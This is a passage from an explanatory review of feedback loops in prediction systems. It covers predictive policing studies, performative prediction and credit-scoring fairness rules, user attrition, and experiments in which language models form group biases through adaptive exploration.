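Simulations depend on assumptions about how officers behave, which a field experiment doesn't need. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, uses data from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, as they disclose in the paper.

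Each day, officers in a division received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and instructions to patrol them when they had time. The map was picked at random from two, one made by an algorithm and one by a police analyst, and the officers did not know which they had. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The algorithm used crimes reported to the police. The analysis covered 510 days across the three divisions.

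The racial and ethnic makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either overall (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly on the algorithm's days, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better forecasts, since more crime took place in the boxes that the algorithm chose. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in the third (8.5% compared with 14.9%).

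The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm did not quickly change who was arrested. But analysts may send patrols disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods, and the trial would show no difference if the algorithm did the same. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show whether arrests were biased to begin with. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a 2021 investigation that found PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided White ones. That finding is compatible with the trial's result. The trial also counted only arrests, so it would have missed an increase in stops and searches.

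The trial also could not have detected a long-term feedback loop. The method changed at random from day to day, so any crimes that officers discovered on the algorithm's days went into the same records that analysts used on theirs. Any distortion from feedback would have affected both methods. To detect it, a department would have to use one method in some divisions and the other elsewhere for a long period, with separate records for each. Using reported crimes would probably have kept the loop weak anyway, as the urn model predicts. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a department uses arrests or discretionary offences instead.

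### New simulations from Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues note that few researchers have examined how these biases develop over time in real deployments. Their February 2026 study is also a simulation, but it uses real crime records from Baltimore. It compares PredPol's algorithm with hot spots policing, the simpler method that the algorithm was meant to replace. Hot spots policing sends officers to places with many past crimes. The researchers tested one version that used a month of records and another that used at least a year.

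The simulation covered 300 days under eight sets of conditions, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any crimes. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime there, two had a 75% chance, and so on. Detected and reported crimes determined where officers went the next day.

All three methods produced feedback loops. PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight conditions and had the smallest racial gap in police presence relative to crime in six. But patrols became more unequal across neighbourhoods over time in all eight conditions under PredPol, in six under the short-memory version of hot spots policing, and in three under the long-memory version. A city that ran a brief comparison might therefore choose the method whose bias grows fastest.

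The direction of the bias depended on the data. PredPol's algorithm shifted patrols toward Black neighbourhoods with records of aggravated assault, but toward White neighbourhoods in most conditions with records of all crimes. Real crime patterns changed during the year and sometimes drew patrols elsewhere, so the bias did not grow steadily as it does in the urn model with fixed crime rates.

The study treats Baltimore's police records as a complete list of crimes. Lum and Isaac's main objection to predictive policing was that such records reflect where police have already been looking. If Baltimore's police had long recorded a larger share of the offences in Black neighbourhoods than elsewhere, the simulation would count the extra records as extra crime, and heavier patrols there would look proportionate. The simulation also leaves out deterrence. In Los Angeles, crime fell as officers spent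 more time in the areas the algorithm selected. If patrols prevent crimes that residents would otherwise have reported, police will receive fewer reports from the places they patrol most, which would weaken the feedback loop and could reverse it.

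## What happens when predictions change the people being judged?

A patrol that deters burglars changes how much crime happens, as well as how much of it the police record. Other predictions can change the outcomes they predict, because institutions act on them. A lender that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. A school that expects a pupil to drop out may offer extra help, which makes dropping out less likely, so the prediction is self-negating. In both cases, the recorded outcome does not show what would have happened without the prediction.

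### Models that help to produce their own data

Economists worried about this problem long before machine learning. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a published forecast would change the economy. But in 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that if the outcome responds to the prediction without sudden jumps, at least one possible prediction will still come true after it is published.

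Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the idea into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, D. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model, so that deploying a model with parameters θ produces the distribution D(θ). The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it helps to produce:

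PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is one person's features and outcome, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Changing θ can reduce the risk in two ways, because θ affects both the predictions and the people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call them learning, which means predicting people better as they are, and steering, which means pushing them toward outcomes that are easier to predict.

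A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. In symbols, θ* is stable if

θ* minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over all θ, with z drawn from D(θ*)

Suppose a lender sets a group's interest rate according to the share p of its members that it expects to default, and the share that then defaults is 0.08 + 0.2p. A prediction of 10% is stable because it leads to a 10% default rate (0.08 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.10). If the lender starts with an unfounded belief that 30% of the group will default, it charges them more and 14% default. After retraining, it predicts 14%, and 10.8% default. With further retraining, the predictions approach 10%. This gradually removes the lender's prejudice, but the early borrowers have already paid too much, and some have defaulted because of it.

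Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

where ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, β how strongly a shift in the data or the model changes the slope of the loss, and γ how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the lending example, with squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.2, so each round removes 80% of the remaining distance.

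If people respond too strongly to predictions, retraining may never produce a stable model. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. A traffic app could have a similar problem if drivers crowded onto whichever road it had just described as clear.

### Stable but unfair

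The lender's false belief faded because its interest rates changed gradually with its predictions. A cut-off can make such a belief permanent. Suppose the lender charges a standard rate to groups with a predicted default rate below 15% and a high rate to all others. In both groups A and B, 10% of borrowers default at the standard rate and 20% at the high rate. If the lender starts by predicting 10% for group A and 20% for group B, it charges A the standard rate and B the high rate, and both predictions come true.

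Retraining changes nothing, and the model is perfectly calibrated for each group. Both groups would have had the same default rate on the same terms, but the data do not show this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. The results about conflicting fairness measures treat a difference in base rates as given, but here the lender's own prices created it.

Choosing the model with the lowest performative risk would not solve the problem either. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with two types of people. In a version with illustrative numbers, 70% of one type and 30% of the other would have the outcome if the model predicted 50% for everyone. Each ten-point change in a prediction moves the true chance two points in the same direction. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, which match the true rates. The model with the lowest risk predicts 83% and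 17%, but the true rates are then 77% and 23%. Its average squared error is still slightly smaller, 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its exaggerated predictions make people's outcomes less uncertain.

In a more extreme case, whatever chance of default the lender predicts becomes the true chance. If it predicts 0% for everyone, nobody defaults, and if it predicts 100%, everybody does. Both predictions are free of errors, so neither calibration nor accuracy gives the lender a reason to prefer the outcome in which nobody defaults. A prediction of 50% is also perfectly calibrated, but it has the largest possible squared error. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can be calibrated to the outcomes it causes, even within a very wide range of subgroups, and still have the highest possible performative risk.

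### When a fairness rule lowers credit scores

A loan can help or harm the borrower, which complicates any rule that requires a bank to lend more to a disadvantaged group. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied what such rules do to people's credit scores afterwards. In their simulations, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting removes 150. For someone who repays with probability ρ, the expected change is

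75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

This is negative whenever ρ is below two thirds. The bank needs a higher chance of repayment than that to break even. It needs 80% if a default costs it four times as much as it earns on a repaid loan, and about 91% if a default costs ten times as much. A bank that cares only about profit therefore turns away some people whom a loan would probably help.

Suppose that of every 100 members of group A, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The bank lends to the safest applicants first, and the scores of people it rejects stay the same.

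| Share of group A that gets a loan | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20% (most profitable) | +10.50 |
| 40% | +14.25 |
| 60% | +6.75 |
| 80% | −0.75 |

Some extra lending helps the group, but once the bank lends to more than 40% of its members, each further loan goes to someone with only a 50% chance of repaying, whose score falls by 37.5 points on average. At 60%, the group's average score still rises, but by less than it would if the bank ignored fairness. At 80%, the average score falls.

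If a bank must lend to the same share of each group, the most profitable share depends partly on the groups' relative sizes. Suppose 80% of group B have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. The bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. If group A is 18% of the population, the bank maximises its profit under the rule by lending to 80% of each group. It loses money on the extra loans to group A, but it would lose more by turning away reliable borrowers in the much larger group B. In this case, the rule lowers group A's average score. If the groups are the same size, the bank lends to 40% of each, which is the best rate for group A. But half the members of group B who would have had loans without the rule no longer get them.

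Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with the Black group making up 18% of the population and the White group 82%. Equal lending rates lowered the Black group's average score when a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, but not when a default cost ten times what it earned. A rule requiring the bank to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay did not lower the Black group's average score at either ratio.

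That second rule is not always safer. Liu and colleagues prove that both rules can raise, lower or leave unchanged a group's average score, and that the second can make a bank lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would if it sought only profit. Both rules are more likely to help when the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay, because it then lends the group too little to begin with. They suggest instead that the bank could decide how much profit it is willing to give up, then choose the lending rate that raises the group's scores the most.

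Helping borrowers may also benefit the bank later. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares lending policies by how they perform on the population each would produce. A bank might only break even on a loan to someone with an 80% chance of repaying, but with Liu and colleagues' numbers, the borrower's credit score rises by 30 points on average, and the bank may profit from the next loan. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if accepting disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them less costly to the bank than rejecting them, then any policy that gives fairness too little weight can be replaced by a fairer one that later serves both sides at least as well, and at least one of them better.

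This result applies when fairness means improving the position of the worse-off group without lending less to anyone. If fairness means equal treatment of the groups, the bank may also have to lend less to the better-off group, and its later gains from one group must outweigh its losses from the other. If the bank measures success by accuracy, it can also appear more successful when a borrower becomes worse off. An applicant with a 50% chance of repaying is hard to classify, but if a default reduces that chance to 10%, the bank can reject the person next time and will usually be right.

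### Users who leave

People can also respond to a bad service by giving up on it, as some speakers do when a voice assistant misunderstands their accents, and the company then has less data from people like them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, represented this process as

users next round = users now × ν(R) + b

where R is a group's average loss, ν(R) is the share of its members who stay at that level of loss, and b is the number of new users. In each round, the company retrains the model to minimise the average loss over everyone who is left, so larger groups count for more.

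A service that starts out equally good for two groups of the same size can still become unfair. Suppose it must choose one setting for everybody. Group 1 prefers −1, group 2 prefers +1, and a user's loss, R, is the squared distance between the chosen setting and the one they prefer. The best compromise is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. If the share of users who stay is e^(−R), about 37% of each group stays.

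Suppose that, by chance, group 1 is 1% larger than usual and group 2 is 1% smaller. The best setting moves to −0.01, which reduces group 1's loss to 0.98 and raises group 2's to 1.02. Slightly more of group 1 stay, and in the next round the imbalance is 1.1%. It keeps growing until the setting suits only one group. If loss affected people's decisions to stay differently, the imbalance could shrink instead. Whether it grows or shrinks depends on how readily people leave and how much an improvement for one group raises the other's loss.

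Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy works without knowing who belongs to which group, which is useful because many online services do not ask. The method, distributionally robust optimisation, trains a model to do well under the worst reweighting of the data within set limits. In practice, the developer picks a cut-off η and minimises the average of

(loss − η)², counting only losses above η

With a cut-off of 0.5, a user with a loss of 0.4 contributes nothing, one with a loss of 0.7 contributes 0.04, and one with a loss of 0.9 contributes 0.16. Training therefore focuses on the people the model serves worst. If the developer knows the minimum share that any group makes up, they can set the limits on the reweighting wide enough to guarantee that no group's average loss exceeds the worst-case average across the allowed reweightings.

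In a simulation with two groups, ordinary training was similarly accurate for both at first, but on most runs accuracy for one group dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds. With the robust method, accuracy for that group stayed at about 80%.

The researchers also tested the method with people. They trained ten autocomplete systems by applying both training methods to five mixtures of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They then asked 1,000 online workers to each type ten tweets using one of the systems, rate it from 1 to 5 and say whether they would keep using it. They used the answers to simulate repeated rounds. The robust method raised the median satisfaction of users typing African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell only slightly for users typing Standard American English.

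The experiment is good evidence that the training method affects how well the system serves each dialect. It is weaker evidence about whether users would leave, because the researchers assigned the tweets, so workers may not have spoken the dialect they were given, and saying they would stop using the system had no consequences for them. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination, and some may just have unusual or faulty data.

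### When a successful warning looks like a mistake

Self-negating predictions create a different problem for anyone who checks a model against outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 pupils in each of two school districts, and each pupil has a 40% chance of dropping out. The first district gives its flagged pupils tutoring that halves the risk, and 20 drop out. The second does nothing, and 40 drop out.

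Pupils in the first district received tutoring and those in the second did not. The positive predictive value is 20% in the first district and 40% in the second, so the model would seem to work worse for pupils in the first. If developers retrained the model on the first district's records, it would classify similar pupils as low-risk. The district would stop tutoring them, and more would drop out again.

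The same thing could happen within one school if teachers offered help more readily to one group of flagged pupils than to another. The predictions would then appear more accurate for the group that received less help. To interpret the error rates, an auditor would need to know what the school did after each warning.

### How much depends on the assumed response

Most of these findings depend on assumptions about how people respond. Pagan and colleagues object that proposals for making decisions fairer over time "largely depend on ad hoc modeling assumptions". Liu and colleagues used real credit scores but assumed that repaying a loan raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. In the lending example above, if defaulting lowered a score by only 75 points, lending to 80% of group A would raise the group's average score by 19.5 points instead of lowering it by 0.75. Equal lending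 rates would then help the group more than lending to maximize profit would.

Liu and colleagues also assume that a rejection leaves a person's score unchanged, and they follow the effects for only one round. Someone the bank rejects might borrow from a more expensive lender and end up worse off than the model predicts. A credit score is also an incomplete measure of welfare, since a borrower who used the money for urgent medical care might be glad of the loan even after defaulting. Valdrighi and colleagues adapted their account of how scores change from Liu and colleagues, so the newer results share many of these limits.

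Small changes in assumptions can also overturn results about retraining. Many theoretical models assume that people rationally adjust their features to get a better decision, such as by opening or closing credit accounts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work showing that if everyone does this, retraining converges to a stable model under reasonable conditions, but if some people do not, a stable model may not exist.

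The theory is still useful because it can show that a rule that sounds protective might do harm, and which facts would determine whether it does. But a regulator would have to find out how loans and rejections affect borrowers today before using the simulated credit scores to decide whether equal lending rates would help them.

Some researchers have tried to study real systems. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2023 evaluation of the software that schools across Wisconsin use to identify pupils at risk of dropping out. Part of it tested whether the predictions negated themselves, as they should if the warnings worked. The evaluation found that the system might have raised graduation rates slightly, but could not rule out that it had no effect. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses data from the German public employment service, where a prediction of long unemployment can lead to a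 place on a training programme. The paper uses these data to illustrate limits on how large a model's error can become when people respond to it. These limits do not measure how much the predictions changed anyone's chances of finding work.

The effect of a prediction is difficult to measure because the prediction depends on the same features that help determine the outcome. If a model always gives pupils with identical features the same score, its records may not show whether they dropped out because of their circumstances or because of how the school responded to the score. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the prediction as a separate possible cause of the outcome, which requires the institution to record every prediction it makes.

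Randomly altering some predictions would separate the two causes, but few people would accept a bail decision made partly at random. A cut-off sometimes offers an alternative. If a school helps every pupil with a predicted risk of at least 40%, it can compare those at 41% with those at 39%, who are similar but received no help. The school would learn little from this about pupils at 80%, who may need a different kind of help.

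## Can language models form new group biases from experience?

The feedback loops described so far work by retraining a model or by changing the people it evaluates. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can develop a bias without either. It produces text by predicting what comes next based on everything already in the conversation. If the conversation includes a record of earlier decisions and their results, that record influences the next decision, even though the numbers inside the model stay the same. Computer scientists call this in-context learning. As a result, a model that treats several groups alike at the start of a task may treat them very differently 40 decisions later.

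### How people come to see differences that do not exist

Psychologists first studied this effect in people. They had usually explained false stereotypes by loyalty to one's own group, mental shortcuts or a lack of contact with minorities. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, designed a game in which false stereotypes could form without any of these. Online workers visited a fictional place called Toma City, home to four invented groups: the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis. In each of 40 rounds, players chose a member of one group to help with a small business, and earned a point if that person helped. In the main version, members of every group helped 90% of the time, but the players did not know this.

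Bai and colleagues modelled a sensible player with a method called Thompson sampling. The simulated player counts each group's successes, s, and failures, f, and describes what it knows about the group's success rate with a beta distribution whose parameters are 1 + s and 1 + f. In each round it draws one value at random from each group's distribution and chooses the group with the highest draw. Its estimate of a group's success rate is

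estimate = (1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

which is 0.50 before any meeting, 0.67 after one success and 0.75 after two.

Suppose the player happens to choose a Tufa first, and the Tufa helps. If the player has chosen only Tufas and all n have helped, the chance of choosing another Tufa is (n + 1) / (n + 4). This is 25% at the start, 40% after one success and 79% after ten. Meanwhile, the estimates for the other three groups stay at 0.50, far below the true rate of 0.90. The lender in the earlier example gave up on a group after a few bad loans, but here the player can neglect a group that has never failed, just because another group succeeded first.

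People behaved much like the simulated player. In an experiment with 399 workers, those who chose their own partners spent about half of the game with one group. Afterwards, they estimated on average that their highest-ranked group would help 86 times out of 100 and their lowest-ranked group 42 times. For other workers, the program picked ten members of each group, and the average estimates were 93 and 76. Ranking each person's groups before averaging creates some of the gap in both cases, so the useful comparison is between the two gaps, which were 44 points when workers chose their partners and 17 when the program did.

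In a second experiment, with 2,005 workers, the effect was smaller, with gaps of 32 and 22 points. Workers who only watched a replay of another player's choices and results had a gap of 35 points, so the lopsided sample was enough to mislead people even when they made no choices themselves. When the groups' true success rates ranged from 10% to 90%, people usually found the best group and judged the groups more accurately. False impressions are therefore a particular risk when every group is good, because a player who has found one good group has little reason to try the others.

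### The game with language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a later version of the game, in which the player makes hiring decisions. The model acts as a consultant to the mayor of Toma City and fills 40 vacancies, one at a time. The jobs, such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor, fall into four classes according to how competent and how warm people expect the workers to be. Each vacancy has one applicant from each of the four groups, and the model has no other information about them. It picks one and receives feedback on whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

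The researchers measured how far each group ended up in its own kind of work. Their stratification index starts from the entropy of a group's jobs, which is highest when the jobs are spread evenly:

index = 2 − H, where H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of the group's jobs that fall in class j. With four classes, H is 2 bits if the jobs are spread evenly and 0 if they are all in one class, so the index runs from 0 to 2. Suppose the Tufas get ten jobs: seven as doctors, two as lawyers and one as a childcare aide. Then H = 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.16, and the index is 0.84. The researchers averaged the index over groups and over repeated runs of the game.

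| How a group's ten jobs are divided among the four classes | Entropy (bits) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 2, 1 | 1.76 | 0.24 |
| 7, 2, 1, 0 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| 8, 2, 0, 0 | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 0.47 | 1.53 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

Random hiring produced an average index of 0.25, because ten jobs rarely divide evenly by chance. The average was 0.84 for human players and 1.39 for the leading models of the time. Among the models Wu and colleagues tested, Qwen 2.5 72B came closest to the human average, scoring 0.89 when it reasoned step by step. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it answered directly, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83, so nearly all of a group's jobs were in one class.

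The index measures how groups are sorted into different jobs, but not whether a group is excluded from jobs altogether. If a model hired only Tufas for all four kinds of job, the Tufas would score 0 and the other groups would have no jobs to measure. Most people would consider that worse than giving each group its own kind of job.

Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strictly than older and smaller ones in every family the researchers compared. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku, which scored no higher than random hiring would. Yet newer models generally do better on BBQ, a set of separate questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models sort more strictly because they draw more precise conclusions from past results. A weak model may look fair because it makes little use of the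 earlier rounds and so chooses almost at random. Newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, so the opposite trends do not show that training a model to pass BBQ makes it sort people more.

### Did the models learn the bias during the game?

The models might have associated the invented names with certain jobs from the start. To check, Wu and colleagues compared the jobs each group got in different runs, using a measure that is 0 when the two mixes of jobs are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If a model put all of a group into one class, but chose the class at random in each run, the measure would average 0.75. The models averaged 0.52 and people averaged 0.47. The Tufas might be doctors in one run and janitors in the next, which suggests that most models learned the pattern from chance results in each game.

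The evidence is weaker for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models that sorted groups most strictly. When it answered directly, it put nearly all of a group's jobs in one class, but the jobs it assigned differed between runs by only 0.30, so it must have given the groups much the same roles each time.

A second check supports the same conclusion. The researchers asked models to fill single vacancies, with no earlier rounds to learn from, and pooled 400 answers from each model and style of prompt. The index was between 0.03 and 0.23, and was highest for Claude Sonnet 4's direct answers. Random hiring would give an index of only about 0.02, because chance unevenness mostly disappears over 400 hires. So some models probably started with slight preferences, although a model that rarely chose some of the groups would also get a higher score. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had no prior associations,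 because all these figures are below the 0.25 for random hiring, but that benchmark comes from games with 40 hires. A slight preference could decide which group gets the first job in a class, and early successes could then lead the model to keep choosing that group.

The game and its invented names had also been in print for years, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. Wu and colleagues' other experiments make this explanation less likely. In one, the model assigned refugees from four very small peoples of Siberia and the Caucasus to Canadian cities. In another, it assigned conscripts to military camps. Neither experiment used points or bonuses. The average index was 1.13 for refugees and 1.26 for conscripts, and the pattern for refugees again varied widely between runs.

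The researchers also tested real groups, labelling the applicants White, Black, Hispanic and Asian and choosing jobs that Americans associate with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the applicants about as strictly as before, with an index between 1.21 and 1.52, but job assignments differed between runs by only 0.14 to 0.30. In this test, the models were mostly repeating familiar stereotypes.

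### What reduced the sorting

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random by giving less likely words a better chance, had little effect. It made no significant difference for three of the four models tested, and the fourth, Qwen 2.5 72B, still scored 0.91. Asking models to reason step by step reduced the index for most of them, but often not significantly.

When only 10% of hires succeeded, the models explored more because they had fewer early successes to settle on, and the index fell. Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 when it answered directly, but 0.31 when it reasoned first. The researchers then gave each job a more realistic success rate, using GPT-4o's guesses about the share of people who could do it, which ranged from 6% to 87%. With these rates, GPT-4o scored 0.82 when answering directly and 0.60 when reasoning.

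Personal details also helped. In the refugee experiment, adding each person's age lowered the index by 0.43 on average, adding education lowered it by 0.59, and adding both lowered it by 0.70. Hair colour and tattoo shape together lowered it by 0.42. Wu and colleagues conclude that relevant details work better, although tattoo shape alone did as well as age. The index may also overstate the improvement. The researchers assigned ages and education levels at random, so a model could have drawn a false conclusion about school-leavers instead of about an ethnic group. An index that tracks only ethnic groups would have recorded this as an improvement.

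The most effective change was to pay for variety. The model earned a bonus for each hire of

bonus = 1 / (1 + k)

where k is the number of people from the same group it had already hired for that class of job. The first Tufa doctor brings a bonus of 1, the second a bonus of 1/2 and the fifth a bonus of 1/5. Since a hire is worth 0.9 points on average without the bonus, a group new to the class is worth 1.9 points, and a group with four earlier hires there is worth 1.1. With this bonus, almost all the models sorted groups less than random hiring did, and less than people who had the same incentive. Gemini was the exception. Telling models to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, sometimes helped but had a much smaller effect.

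Unlike the bonus for uncertainty in Li and colleagues' hiring study, this one depends only on how many people from the group the model has hired, regardless of how well they did. It can therefore push a model away from good choices. When Wu and colleagues secretly made each group suited to a different class of job, the bonus lowered the share of successful hires.

### Is unequal hiring a mistake in this game?

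The models were instructed to make as many good hires as possible. Because everyone had a 90% success rate, any way of filling the 40 jobs produces 36 good hires on average. A model that gives every doctor's job to a Tufa does as well as one that rotates among the groups. Exploring would not have raised that average, so the sorting is not a failure at the assigned task.

The allocation could still be unfair. If Toma City were real, the Wekis who kept getting janitors' jobs would have a strong complaint, because the model chose between applicants only by their group. An employer can sometimes defend an unequal result by showing that the alternative would cost too much, but in this game the groups had equal success rates, so a fair allocation would not have led to fewer successes. The model could not know that at the start, but it could have found out at little risk.

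The results are weaker evidence that the models believed the groups differed. Bai and colleagues asked people to estimate each group's success rate, and many estimated incorrectly, but in the main hiring game, Wu and colleagues recorded only whom the models hired. A player who thinks all four groups are probably equal might still keep hiring from the one that has worked out so far.

In one experiment, the researchers asked the models what they had learned. Each group now had a 90% success rate in one class of job and 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But this test was very hard, because the models had only about ten hires per class of job to compare four similar groups. A player who divided those hires evenly among the groups and then named the one with the best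 record would be right only about a third of the time. The 80-round version is more revealing, because the same strategy would be right about 39% of the time. The models were right only 26.2% of the time, even though they knew from the start that they had twice as many rounds.

The setting also makes sorting more likely than in most workplaces. The applicants have no CVs, so the model must choose by group or at random, and the researchers tell it that jobs may need different skills. A system that assesses each application in a fresh conversation cannot learn from earlier hires in this way. The risk is greater for an AI agent that keeps a memory of its decisions and their results. When the researchers set up two models as simple agents that made assignments through a software tool, the index was 1.11 for GPT-4o and 1.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

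The most recent models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, date from 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. If the trend within each family continued, current models would sort people even more strictly. But a more capable model might detect that the groups perform equally well, or that it has hardly tried some of them. The results for older models do not show which has happened.

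### Biases that appear when models interact

In the hiring game, one model learns from its own results, but models can also learn from one another. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied this with a naming game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. They repeatedly picked two of 24 copies of a language model at random, and each of the two chose a letter from a list. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; if not, both lost 50. Each copy had a record of its last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a larger population.

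For all four models tested, every copy in a population eventually used the same letter. When the choice was between Q and M, copies with no memory picked each letter about equally often, so populations should have been equally likely to agree on either. Instead, each model's populations agreed on one letter more often than the other.

Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened in Llama 3.1 70B. On its first move, a copy chose M 50.8% of the time, not significantly different from half. After a match it almost always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. But by the third move, it treated Q and M differently. A copy that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M on the third move was 56.3%. Copies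 then met M more often in successful rounds, which made them even more likely to use it.

Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias among individually unbiased agents, which is true if "unbiased" refers to the first move. But each copy responds unevenly to mirror-image histories, and the researchers could measure this in a single copy by giving it a history. A test with an empty memory cannot find this bias, and interaction amplifies it because every copy has the same one. The study did not test populations of different models, which might behave differently.

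The size of the effect depends on the model and the words. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) extended the experiment to 11 pairs of words and four other sets of models, again in populations of 24. For each pair, Llama populations agreed on the same word almost every time, while GPT populations showed only mild collective effects.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, dispute that such results are evidence of emergence. The naming game is a well-known experiment, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of it and of the agreement players are expected to reach. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that recognising a game does not prove that a model is following a remembered script, and that differences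 in collective bias between models are hard to explain by leaked data alone. The objection is stronger against the agreement than against the bias, because remembering the published experiments could lead models to settle on one name but would not lead them to prefer M to Q.

A preference for a letter harms nobody, and Ashery and colleagues leave experiments on norms about gender or race to future work. The same process could matter if agents working for different landlords had to agree on a rule for ranking tenants. Testing each agent alone, before it has interacted with the others, could miss the bias in the rule they later adopt.

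### Biases from training

These experiments may seem to conflict with evidence that language models acquire their biases early and keep them. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of its training. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and answer helpfully.

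The study used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, where one version fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. For example, one version may call the people of a certain country lazy and the other diligent. The researchers recorded how often the model assigned the stereotyped version a higher probability. In OLMo 2 1B, a small model with public checkpoints, this score rose most sharply in roughly the first 7% of pretraining, as the model was acquiring basic language skills. Later training changed it only slightly.

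Yahia and colleagues think that models learn stereotypes in the same way as other patterns of words. In support of this, models tended to have stronger stereotyped preferences when the relevant words appeared together more often in the training text. Ten versions of another model, trained identically except for their random starting points, had similar overall scores on one of the tests, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by as much as 19 percentage points.

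Both findings can hold because Yahia and colleagues measured associations with familiar groups, which a model learns in training, while Wu and colleagues' hiring game mostly tested how a trained model used new evidence about groups it had little or no information on. Training may produce a general tendency to repeat what has worked, while luck in a particular game determines which group benefits. With real ethnic groups, the learned associations outweighed luck, and the model gave the same groups the same kinds of job in run after run.

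Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to start in pretraining. That could weaken old stereotypes but would not necessarily prevent new ones, since models sorted Tufas into particular jobs even though the training text presumably contained few or no stereotypes about them. The checkpoints also came from models with at most 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models in the hiring game, so they are not evidence of how stable the biases of larger models are.

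### Copying what people did

A model can also pick up a bias by reading about people's choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one experiment, the models read that people preferred, for example, 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. These choices do not show that people like Tenits better, because anyone would take the larger sum. The models nevertheless favoured Tenits in their own choices, about as much as when they read about people who had given up money to get Tenits. In all of its written answers, GPT-4o treated the choices as evidence of a preference for the currency.

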